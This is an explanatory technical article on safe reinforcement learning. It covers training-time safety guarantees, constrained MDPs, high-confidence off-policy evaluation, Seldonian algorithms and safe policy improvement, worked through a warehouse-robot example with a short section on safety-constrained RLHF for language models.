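# Safe Reinforcement Learning with Guarantees During Training

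## What can be promised while an agent is still learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots, data-centre cooling and medical treatment. Mistakes that would be harmless in a game can do damage in a hospital or a warehouse, and safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that tries to limit that damage. Many of its methods aim only for safety after training. It is harder to ensure safety from the first trial onwards, while the agent still knows little about what its actions do.

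The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot, its position, speed and load), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward collected in it is the return. Many authors discount the return, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy is then

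$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities and the rewards, so it cannot compute the best policy from them. It has to explore, which means taking actions that look inferior, or that nobody has tried, to find out what they lead to.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from the dock to the shelves. Each trip is an episode with a return between 0 and 1. The robot's baseline policy is an established route that earns 0.70 on average. The owner will accept a 10% loss while the robot learns, so the floor is 0.63. The robot has never tried a shortcut between two racks, where a clear run would earn 0.90 and a collision would earn 0. If the probability of a collision is $p$, the shortcut earns $0.90(1-p)$ on average, which beats the established route when $p$ is below about 22%. Nobody knows $p$, and the robot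 learns nothing about it by staying on the established route.

### Why ordinary exploration is no protection

The simplest way to explore is at random. An "epsilon-greedy" agent takes the action it currently rates best, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. At a junction with two turnings, a robot with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes the shortcut on about one trip in twenty, even after it has learned to rate the shortcut as the worse choice. The main alternative is optimism, which assigns every poorly known action the best value still consistent with the data. An optimistic robot rates the shortcut at 0.90 because it has no data on $p$, so it takes the shortcut on the first trip.

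*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that neither random nor optimistic exploration tries to avoid danger. It adds that more sophisticated exploration can be worse, because an agent that consistently pursues a bad plan over many steps may do more harm than one that acts at random. In a grid-world experiment in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an explorer adapted from R-MAX, a standard optimistic algorithm, acts greedily. It takes a risk on its second move without harm, then gets stuck on its third.

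These algorithms do come with proofs, but of something else. The standard measure is regret, the reward lost over the whole of learning compared with always using the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the best algorithms keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, and no algorithm can improve on that order. Since this grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

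A small average loss can still include many bad trips. Suppose the robot has a regret bound of $\sqrt{K}$ and makes 10,000 trips, so its total loss is at most 100. That could mean an unnoticeable loss of 0.01 on every trip or, if the best route earns 0.90, 111 trips that earn nothing at all. Over a million trips, the bound permits ten times as many failed trips, although their maximum share falls from about 1.1% to 0.1%. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of drug treatment, where a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects, and an algorithm with optimal regret could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients.

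A different kind of proof covers only the policy that learning produces. An algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if with probability at least $1-\delta$ it delivers a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a stated number of episodes. In the standard finite case, that number is of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, and the guarantee places no limit on what the agent does during those episodes. A common variant limits the number of episodes with a loss above $\varepsilon$, but those episodes can still be as bad as the environment allows. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends PAC guarantees for clinical trials and vehicle control, arguing that a trial cannot assign patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. Steier is right about the danger, but a plain PAC guarantee does not prevent it.

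The algorithm in *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) outputs bounds before each episode on the return of the policy it is about to run. A human can then step in when the bound looks poor. This warning is useful, but somebody still has to decide what the robot does instead.

### Costs and limits

To state a safety requirement that the agent cannot trade away for reward, most of the field uses the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The formalism goes back to a book by Eitan Altman, which its publisher Routledge describes as the study of a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays low and throughput high. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration. Beside the reward there are one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each with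 a limit $d_i$, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit. Its constraint margin for limit $i$ is $d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi)$, which is positive when the policy's expected cost is below the limit. For the robot, suppose each collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and costs are not discounted. A limit of 0.01 then allows one expected collision per hundred trips. If the established route has a collision rate of 0.002, its margin is 0.008.

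Choosing a collision penalty to subtract from the reward requires facts the designer does not have. If the shortcut ends in a collision on one trip in ten, which is ten times the permitted rate, its return is 0.81 against 0.70 for the old route, and any penalty below about 1.1 per collision still leaves the shortcut with the higher return. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) object to weighted sums in general because the weights need tuning, and even then nothing guarantees that the policy respects the limit.

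The CMDP formula constrains only the final policy, so an algorithm can solve it perfectly even after ten thousand collisions during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) therefore imposes the limit on the policy of every training episode, $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for all $n$. It adds up the lost reward as regret but does not forbid it, so a robot may be slow while it learns but not unsafe. This is safe exploration in the strict sense, which requires every policy the agent executes to satisfy the constraints, including any policy it runs only to gather data.

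### Three promises

Papers use the word "safe" for three kinds of guarantee during training: that costs stay under a limit, that performance never falls far below a trusted baseline, and that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Each kind has stronger and weaker versions, which differ enough that two "zero violation" results may have little in common.

**Cost under a limit.** In a strong version of this promise, from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, the requirement is

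$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_k) \le d \ \text{ for all } k = 1,\dots,K\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The expectation inside $J_c$ averages over chance events within a single trip, while the outer probability covers the risk that the data gathered so far have left the algorithm with a wrong estimate of the environment. Collisions can therefore happen even when the guarantee holds, and a thousand trips at a rate of 0.01 produce about ten of them. The probability $1-\delta$ applies to all $K$ episodes jointly, which is much stronger than 99% confidence in each episode separately. A proof has to divide $\delta$ among everything that could go wrong. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, assigns half to an opening phase that runs only a policy known to be safe, and half to the exploration and planning that follow.

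Weaker guarantees allow violations but bound their sum. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, earlier optimistic algorithms let the total violation grow in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, which has the same defect as a regret bound. The total also depends on whether safe policies can offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 0.01, and the robot runs one policy with expected cost 0 and then one with expected cost 0.02. The total violation is 0 with offsetting and 0.01 without it. Cumulative violation properly means the sum without offsetting, because a safe trip doesn't undo the harm done on another, but Liu and colleagues use the sum with offsetting in their result on bounded violation.

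The weakest common guarantee covers only the final policy. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sort the literature by seven forms of constraint and mark which methods have a proof of safety during training and which have one only after convergence. For the constraint on expected total cost, only one of the listed methods that learn by interacting with the environment has a proof of safety during training. Several of the best-known methods in this group have no proof of either kind. The list is selective and omits the method of Liu and colleagues, but the phrase "constrained reinforcement learning" does not by itself imply any protection while the agent learns.

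**Performance close to a baseline.** Here the yardstick is a policy $\pi_b$ already in use, and the promise is that the learner earns at least $(1-\alpha)$ of what the baseline would, with $\alpha = 0.1$ for the robot. Pinning this down takes more care than one might expect. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, first consider comparing the rewards actually collected, and find that no algorithm can keep such a promise, since even the optimal policy has unlucky runs. Averaging over all the runs the learning algorithm might have had would remove the luck. But the learner lives through only one run and has no reliable way to estimate that average. They settle on taking the policies executed so far as fixed and adding up their expected returns:

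$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} J(\pi_j) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_b) \qquad \text{for every } k, \text{ with high probability}.$$

This promise is cumulative, so surplus from earlier trips can offset a bad one later. Each trip on the established route leaves the robot 0.07 above the floor of 0.63. After nine such trips its surplus is 0.63, enough for a tenth trip under a policy with an expected return of zero. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by requiring that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected return stays above the floor in every episode. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), which studies decision problems with no changing state, instead considers loosening the cumulative promise so that a manager verifies it only at set checkpoints, say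 every few days.

Li and colleagues defend the per-episode version with the example of a robot that must not suffer damage while it learns to walk. The formula cannot guarantee this, because its floor applies only to expected return. When $p$ is 30%, a policy that takes the shortcut on every trip just meets the floor of 0.63, even though three trips in ten would end in a collision. A baseline guarantee protects the owner's income, but it protects the racks only to the extent that the reward reflects the damage.

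**No visit to an unsafe state.** The third promise applies at every step instead of on average. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires $h(x_t) \le 0$ at every step $t$, where $x_t$ is the state and $h$ is positive exactly in the unsafe states. Torque limits on a robot arm call for this kind of promise, because exceeding them once can ruin the hardware.

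An agent must check more than whether its next state is acceptable, because it may already be unable to avoid an unacceptable one later. A robot rolling towards a rack, for example, may not have hit it yet but be moving too fast to brake in time. Yang and colleagues therefore confine the agent to a "feasible zone", a set of state-action pairs from which it can keep all future states acceptable. The agent has to find this zone without fully knowing the environment, so they use a model that gives, for each action, the set of all states that might follow. An action counts as safe only if every state in that set lies within the zone, however improbable some of them are. The method therefore needs an initial model, and without any prior knowledge it is almost impossible to guarantee safety during training.

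A promise of "never" also requires a bound on the worst outcome. Wendl and colleagues assume Gaussian noise in their theory, so arbitrarily large disturbances have some small probability, and no choice of action can rule them all out. The promise can then only limit the probability of entering an unsafe state. A limit on expected cost can provide this, because the probability of at least one visit is never larger than the expected number of visits. For example, a limit of 0.01 on expected collisions per trip caps the chance of a collision on any one trip at 1%. Over a hundred independent trips, the chance of at least one collision could still reach 63%, so it matters whether a quoted failure probability is per episode or for the whole of training.

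| Promise | Condition | Over what period | With what certainty | For the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under a limit | $J_c(\pi_k) \le d$ | each episode, summed over episodes, or final policy only | expected cost, usually with confidence $1-\delta$ | at most 1 expected collision per 100 trips |
| Close to the baseline | $J(\pi_k) \ge (1-\alpha)J(\pi_b)$ | each episode, cumulatively, or at checkpoints | expected return, with confidence $1-\delta$ | average return of at least 0.63 |
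| No unsafe state | $h(x_t) \le 0$ | each step | always, or up to a stated probability | no contact with a rack |

Formally, a baseline guarantee is a special case of a cost limit, where the cost is lost reward and the limit is the tolerated loss. In practice, the guarantees differ in what the designer has to supply. A cost limit needs a cost signal that registers the harm, a baseline guarantee needs a policy good enough to be worth staying close to, and an unsafe-state guarantee needs some advance knowledge of how the environment responds.

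### Why not learn in a simulator?

An agent that crashes in a simulator harms nobody, so simulation is the sensible way to train when the simulator is accurate enough. Yang and colleagues agree that safe exploration is then unnecessary, but note that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and road vehicles, because the physics is complex and data on the particular task are scarce. Ray and colleagues expected the added difficulty of simulating human behaviour to push training into the real world. The warehouse owner can model the width of the gap between the racks, but it is harder to model how often somebody leaves a pallet in the gap or steps out of it, and $p$ depends on those frequencies.

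A simulator still helps, because it reduces what the agent must learn by trial. Wendl and colleagues formalize this by letting $\mu_0$ be the simulator's prediction of the next state and assuming that the true dynamics $f$ differ from it by at most a known amount $u$ for each state and action, so $|f - \mu_0| \le u$. A policy that respects the cost limit in every environment within that band also respects it in the real one, so it can serve as a safe starting point for learning there. If the band is wide, the starting policy has to be cautious, and the robot must do most of its learning on the warehouse floor. If the true gap is larger than $u$, safety is no longer guaranteed, and only data from the real warehouse can reveal the error.

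## Testing a new policy on logged data before using it

After a year of work, the warehouse has a log of the states, actions and rewards from every trip the robot made. An engineer can use this log both to design a new policy and to evaluate it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from episodes that another policy produced, so the engineer can wait for evidence that the new policy is better before running it on the robot. A single estimate may be too high by chance, so a lower confidence bound, which the true return exceeds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is stronger evidence.

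### The test, step by step

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, used such bounds to decide when a new policy may replace an old one. The user chooses a floor $\rho_-$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm then returns a policy whose expected return is below the floor with probability at most $\delta$. It has four steps:

1. Divide the logged episodes into a training part (one fifth) and a test part (four fifths).
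2. Search for a single candidate policy on the training part. The search picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return from the test part.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline policy stays in use.

The data is split because a search over many policies tends to find ones that score well by luck. If two policies take the same test and each has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass can be as high as 10%, and real searches cover far more than two policies. Testing a single candidate on fresh data keeps the chance at 5% even if the search was poor, although the robot will then miss improvements that a better search would have found.

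With few episodes, the search often finds a candidate that scores well on the training part but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and choose the proportions by cross-validation. On mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the strictest version of the algorithm found an improvement with 400 episodes instead of 900. The next section covers other methods, which build closeness to the baseline into the policy itself.

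The user chooses the floor. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the initial policy's return. If that estimate is 0.70 and the true return is 0.72, the test can approve a policy with a return of 0.71, which is above the floor but worse than the initial policy. To guard against this, the engineer would also need an upper confidence bound on the initial policy's return, and would have to divide $\delta$ between the two bounds.

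### Reweighting the log

The third step needs an estimate of the candidate's return from trips that the candidate did not make. The standard tool is importance sampling. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of a whole trip $\tau$ is

$$\Pr(\tau\mid\pi) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Dividing this by the same expression for the baseline $\pi_b$ cancels every factor that belongs to the environment. What remains is the importance weight

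$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If $R(\tau)$ is the return of the trip, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_b}\big[w(\tau)R(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)}\,R(\tau) = J(\pi).$$

A trip that the candidate would make twice as often as the baseline gets a weight of two, and the average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return. The engineer needs the two policies' action probabilities but no model of the warehouse.

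The weights can become very large. Suppose a trip passes ten junctions with two turnings each, the baseline chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, and the candidate always takes one particular turning at each junction. On average, only one logged trip in 1,024 matches the candidate's choices at all ten junctions. A matching trip has a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and every other trip has a weight of zero.

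### How many trips the test needs

A concentration inequality turns the average of the weighted returns into a lower bound. The simplest is Hoeffding's. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent, lie between 0 and $b$ and have the same mean, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i \;-\; b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Take returns between 0 and 1, a baseline of 0.70 and $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose first that the candidate makes the trips itself and averages 0.76. No weights are necessary, so $b=1$. The subtracted term must not exceed 0.06, which requires

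$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{2\times 0.06^2} \approx 416.1,$$

or 417 trips. (A policy whose true mean is 0.76 will average less than that about half the time, so a reliable pass takes more.)

With logged trips and weights of up to 1,024, $b$ is 1,024 and the requirement grows by a factor of $1{,}024^2$, to about 436 million trips, or nearly 1,200 years of data at a thousand trips a day. About 426,000 of those trips would match the candidate exactly, a thousand times as many as the candidate would need if it drove the trips itself. Much of this excess arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible value and doesn't account for how rarely it occurs.

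### Tighter bounds and what they assume

The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance $\hat V$ as well, and subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The range $b$ is now divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. In the ten-junction example, about 1.9 million trips are enough even if every return is 0 or 1, which makes the variance as large as possible.

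Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, went further by capping each weighted return at a threshold $c$. Weighted returns are never negative, so capping them can only lower their mean, and a lower bound on the capped mean is also valid for the true one. A small cap throws away real return and a large one brings back the range problem. They choose $c$ on one twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. On a simplified mountain car with 100,000 episodes, the weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest one observed was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion:

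| Inequality | What it depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | largest possible value and sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | whole sample, including its largest value | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein | chosen cap and sample variance | 0.154 |

The capped bound relies on no false assumptions, but it can still require a lot of data. In the same paper, Thomas and colleagues tested an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's website data. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. They needed two million episodes to show an improvement with 95% confidence, and the lower bound was then only 0.077. Another three million episodes raised the bound to 0.0803. Collecting that many episodes is practical for a busy website but not for a warehouse robot.

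Approximate bounds need fewer episodes. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, which would reduce the number of trips needed in the ten-junction example to about 585,000. The bootstrap resamples the data many times to estimate how much the average varies. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm with such a bound "semi-safe" because it relies on a false but reasonable assumption. When they repeated their improvement test as data came in, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 episodes. The test allowed a 5% rate of wrong approvals. The actual rate stayed below 0.6% on mountain car and was zero on the other two test problems.

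Small samples are riskier. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) simulated tests on data from a messaging experiment with an error allowance of 10%. With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies that one approximate method returned were unsafe. The method may still have met its guarantee, because the allowance limits how often a run ends with an unsafe policy, and runs that keep the baseline count as successes. But an owner who reads "90% confidence" as "nine in ten approved policies are good" could be badly wrong with any test of this kind, because if every candidate is bad, every approved one is bad too.

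Changing the estimator also reduces the amount of data needed. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips, which reduces the variance but introduces a bias. Thomas and colleagues use it to rank candidates and keep the unbiased version for the safety test. A model-based estimator fits a model of the environment to the log and simulates the candidate in it. This uses every trip, since even one that differs from the candidate's choices at nine junctions provides information about the tenth. But if the model leaves something out, such as pallets in the gap, more data will not remove the error. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) states that exact bounds require a prohibitive amount of data in fields such as robotics, and accepts approximate ones instead.

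*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar choice for a driving planner. The planner adopts a new policy only when a bootstrap lower bound on its return is above the estimated return of the current policy, and it uses a rule-based driver whenever the learned policy is worse. Its return was 44.7% higher than that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm without such a test, when another car cut in suddenly, and 108.2% higher in emergency braking. The paper describes the improvement as monotonic, but because the bound is bootstrapped and the baseline is estimated, monotonic improvement is likely, not certain.

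### What the log must contain

Importance sampling can evaluate only actions that the baseline sometimes takes. The warehouse robot has never taken the shortcut, so no logged trip matches a policy that always takes it, and that policy's estimated return is zero. Thomas and colleagues prove that missing actions can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound stays valid. The robot stays safe, but it will never be allowed to use the shortcut, however long the log becomes.

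With costs, the error makes the candidate look better instead of worse. If the engineer estimates the shortcut's collision rate the same way, the missing trips contribute no collisions and the shortcut looks perfectly safe. One remedy is to estimate the probability of a trip *without* a collision, so that missing trips count against the candidate.

The log therefore needs some trips through the gap, and those trips are risky. Suppose the baseline takes the shortcut at random on 1% of trips, and the shortcut earns 0.76 on average, which means a collision on about 16% of attempts. The weights are then as large as 100, and the empirical Bernstein inequality needs about 166,000 trips to show an improvement over 0.70. About 1,660 of those trips use the shortcut, and about 260 of them end in a collision. These collisions happen while the log is being collected, and the test itself causes none.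 Methods that explore while they learn also need data on the actions they evaluate. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) assumes a limit on how far any policy under consideration may diverge from the policies already run.

The engineer must also know the probability with which the baseline chose each action. Software can record these probabilities, but if human drivers produced the log, someone has to estimate them. Errors multiply along the trip. If each probability is 10% too low, a weight over ten steps is too large by a factor of 2.9, and the lower bound is no longer valid.

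Finally, the environment must not change between logging the data and using the policy. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate, and mention that advertising firms often retrain daily for this reason. This requirement conflicts with the need for a lot of data. At a thousand trips a day, the 1.9 million trips in the ten-junction example would take more than five years to collect, and few warehouses keep the same layout for that long.

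### Seldonian algorithms

Because a test of returns misses any harm that the reward leaves out, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the method to any harm that the user can measure. They call an algorithm $a$ "Seldonian", after a fictional character, if for data $D$ it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

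where $g$ is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. There can be several such constraints, each with its own $\delta$. For a cost limit, $g$ is the expected cost minus the limit. If many hospitals each ran the algorithm on their own records, at most a fraction $\delta$ of them would be likely to receive an unacceptable policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts this with conformal methods, which bound the expected loss on average instead.

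The reinforcement learning experiment in the 2019 paper concerns type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient uses a formula called a bolus calculator to decide how much insulin to inject. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The Seldonian algorithm adjusted the calculator using data from a detailed simulator of human metabolism, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial treatment. A comparison algorithm chose the policy with the best importance-sampling estimate. Although its reward penalized low blood sugar, it often proposed treatments that made the problem worse. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

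The guarantee is relative to the initial treatment, so a new treatment that causes many dangerous lows passes if the initial one caused as many. Thomas and colleagues also say their framework does not address harms the user never considered.

A tutorial from the same research group, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, shows how much depends on the range of policies considered. A physician specifies a range for two settings of the calculator, and the log contains 2,500 simulated days, nearly seven years, with settings drawn uniformly from that range. The algorithm looks for a better region inside it. When the region could shrink freely, the algorithm reduced it until it contained only a few logged days that happened to go well. The tutorial therefore fixed the region at one third of the original area. Because the settings are drawn uniformly and chosen only once per day, each logged day inside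 the region has an importance weight of exactly 3, with no further weights to multiply. On one logged day shown in the tutorial, the simulated patient's blood sugar falls so low that the simulation stops, so for a real patient, collecting this log could have been the most dangerous part of the procedure.

### Language models

With a language model, a developer can generate answers from the candidate and score them before any user sees them, so there is no need for logged data from another policy or for importance weights. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian method in this setting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted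 reward. Chittepu and colleagues train a separate cost model $C$ on judgements of which answer is more harmful. During training they impose a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are the sample mean and standard deviation, $\tau$ is the limit and $K(\delta)$ sets the safety margin. They then compute an upper confidence bound on the finished model's expected cost from held-out prompts, and release the model only if that bound is within the limit. Barrier methods, which a later section covers, try instead to keep every policy produced during training within the limit.

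With $\delta = 0.1$, the method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%, so this is fair evidence that the rate is lower. It is little evidence that the safety test works, because every candidate passed. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tried five limits of increasing strictness. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the pessimistic margin or the test, failed the two strictest. Each comparison rests on a single trial.

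The proof treats the average cost as normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, which a malicious user will not do. The larger weakness is the cost model. Its training objective depends only on the *difference* in cost between two answers, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the human judgements equally well. Safe RLHF has extra terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave them out, so a cost limit of zero does not correspond to a fixed level of harm. And since the constraint applies to an average, many very mild answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

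### Many candidates and repeated tests

Holding back test data works poorly when improvements are small compared with the noise. The policy that looks best on one half of the data often looks ordinary on the other, so the test rejects it even if a slightly different choice would have passed. The main alternative is to test all $M$ policies on all the data and allow each test an error probability of only $\delta/M$ (the Bonferroni correction). Under Hoeffding's inequality, this requires less extra data than one might expect. Testing 2,949 policies instead of one raises the number of trips needed in the first example from 417 to 1,526.

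Cho and colleagues propose a third way, for problems with a single decision per user and no changing state. Their algorithm, SNPL, computes lower bounds for every policy on the full data set, adds random noise to them and shortlists up to a set number of policies whose noisy bounds exceed a noisy threshold. The noise ensures that changing one observation alters the probability of any particular shortlist by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The shortlist cannot fit chance patterns in the data too closely, so SNPL can test the shortlisted policies on the same data at a slightly stricter error level. With the settings in their experiments, the error level falls from 10% to about 8%.

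SNPL was tested on data from a technology company's text-message experiment, with 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations. The goal was to find a policy that would improve user retention without raising messaging costs by more than half. In simulations with 12,000 observations drawn from these data, SNPL found an acceptable policy 99.3% of the time, compared with 34% for the best alternative with an equally strict guarantee. The test still involved splitting the data, since the company had already used most of its 1.2 million observations to construct the policies. On synthetic data with clearer effects and 2,500 policies, SNPL found an acceptable policy only 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction. SNPL's benefits outweigh the noise it adds when effects are hard to detect and there are many candidate policies.

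Repeating the procedure over time raises a similar problem. Thomas and colleagues' incremental algorithm, Daedalus, runs the best approved policy, adds the new episodes to the log and tests another candidate. This makes better use of data, because episodes from a good policy are more informative about similar and better ones. After 200 episodes on mountain car, a single round of improvement with the approximate bounds reached a return of about 0.6, while the incremental version reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

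However, each round adds another chance of error. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$, so at $\delta = 0.05$ the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. Using $\delta = 0.0025$ would keep the bound over 20 rounds at 0.05, and under Hoeffding's inequality each test would need only twice as many trips. The version of Daedalus that the 2015 paper recommends also reuses old test data, and the paper's proof covers that version only up to the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues judged the resulting error to be small compared with how conservative their strictest bound is.

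Small losses can add up over a sequence of correct decisions if each version only has to be nearly as good as the last. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, studied this in systems that repeatedly revise a language model's prompt, but the arithmetic also applies to robots. Suppose each update must raise the average return and may lower the return on fragile parcels by at most 0.02. Ten updates can then lower the return on fragile parcels by 0.20, even though each one passed. If every update is instead compared with the original policy, the total loss cannot exceed 0.02 plus the estimation error. In their experiments with real language models, when updates were tested only on the average, performance on some type of task collapsed in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. None of these losses was visible in the final version, so an evaluation at the end would have missed them. When each type of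 task had to stay close to its starting level, there were no such losses in 30 runs.

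## Departing from the baseline only where data are plentiful

A high-confidence test accepts or rejects a whole policy. Suppose a new policy for the warehouse robot performs better than the baseline at nine junctions but badly at a tenth, which appears only a few times in the log. A sound test will probably reject the policy, and the robot loses all nine improvements. The alternative is to decide junction by junction, changing the baseline only where the log has plenty of data.

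Researchers call the underlying task the safe policy improvement problem. Given a fixed log and a baseline policy $\pi_b$, the algorithm must find a policy $\pi$ such that

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a tolerated loss. Despite the name, a policy can meet this condition and still be slightly worse than the baseline.

### Why the worst plausible model is too cautious

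Most methods start by estimating a model from the log. If the log contains $N(s,a)$ visits to state $s$ in which the robot took action $a$, the estimated probability $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the fraction of those visits that led to $s'$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the following bound holds for all state-action pairs at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

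Any model within these bounds is plausible. One way to be safe is to choose the policy with the highest return in the worst plausible model. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) tried this in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, on a small grid where the agent has to reach a corner. The resulting policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, instead of heading for the corner.

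Checking such a policy against the baseline afterwards can reject a real improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which both policies pass through a state worth anything from −10 to +10, and the new policy earns 1 more on the way there. A test that compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, +10, rejects the new policy, even though it is better by 1 whatever the state is worth.

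Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within the same model:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M}\big(J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_b)\big),$$

where $M$ ranges over the plausible models and $J_M$ is the return in model $M$. The baseline itself scores zero, so the best policy can never score less, and it is at least as good as the baseline whenever the true environment is among the plausible models. It may have to choose at random. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 in the first of two plausible models and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither guarantees any gain, but flipping a coin between them guarantees an expected gain of 1/2.

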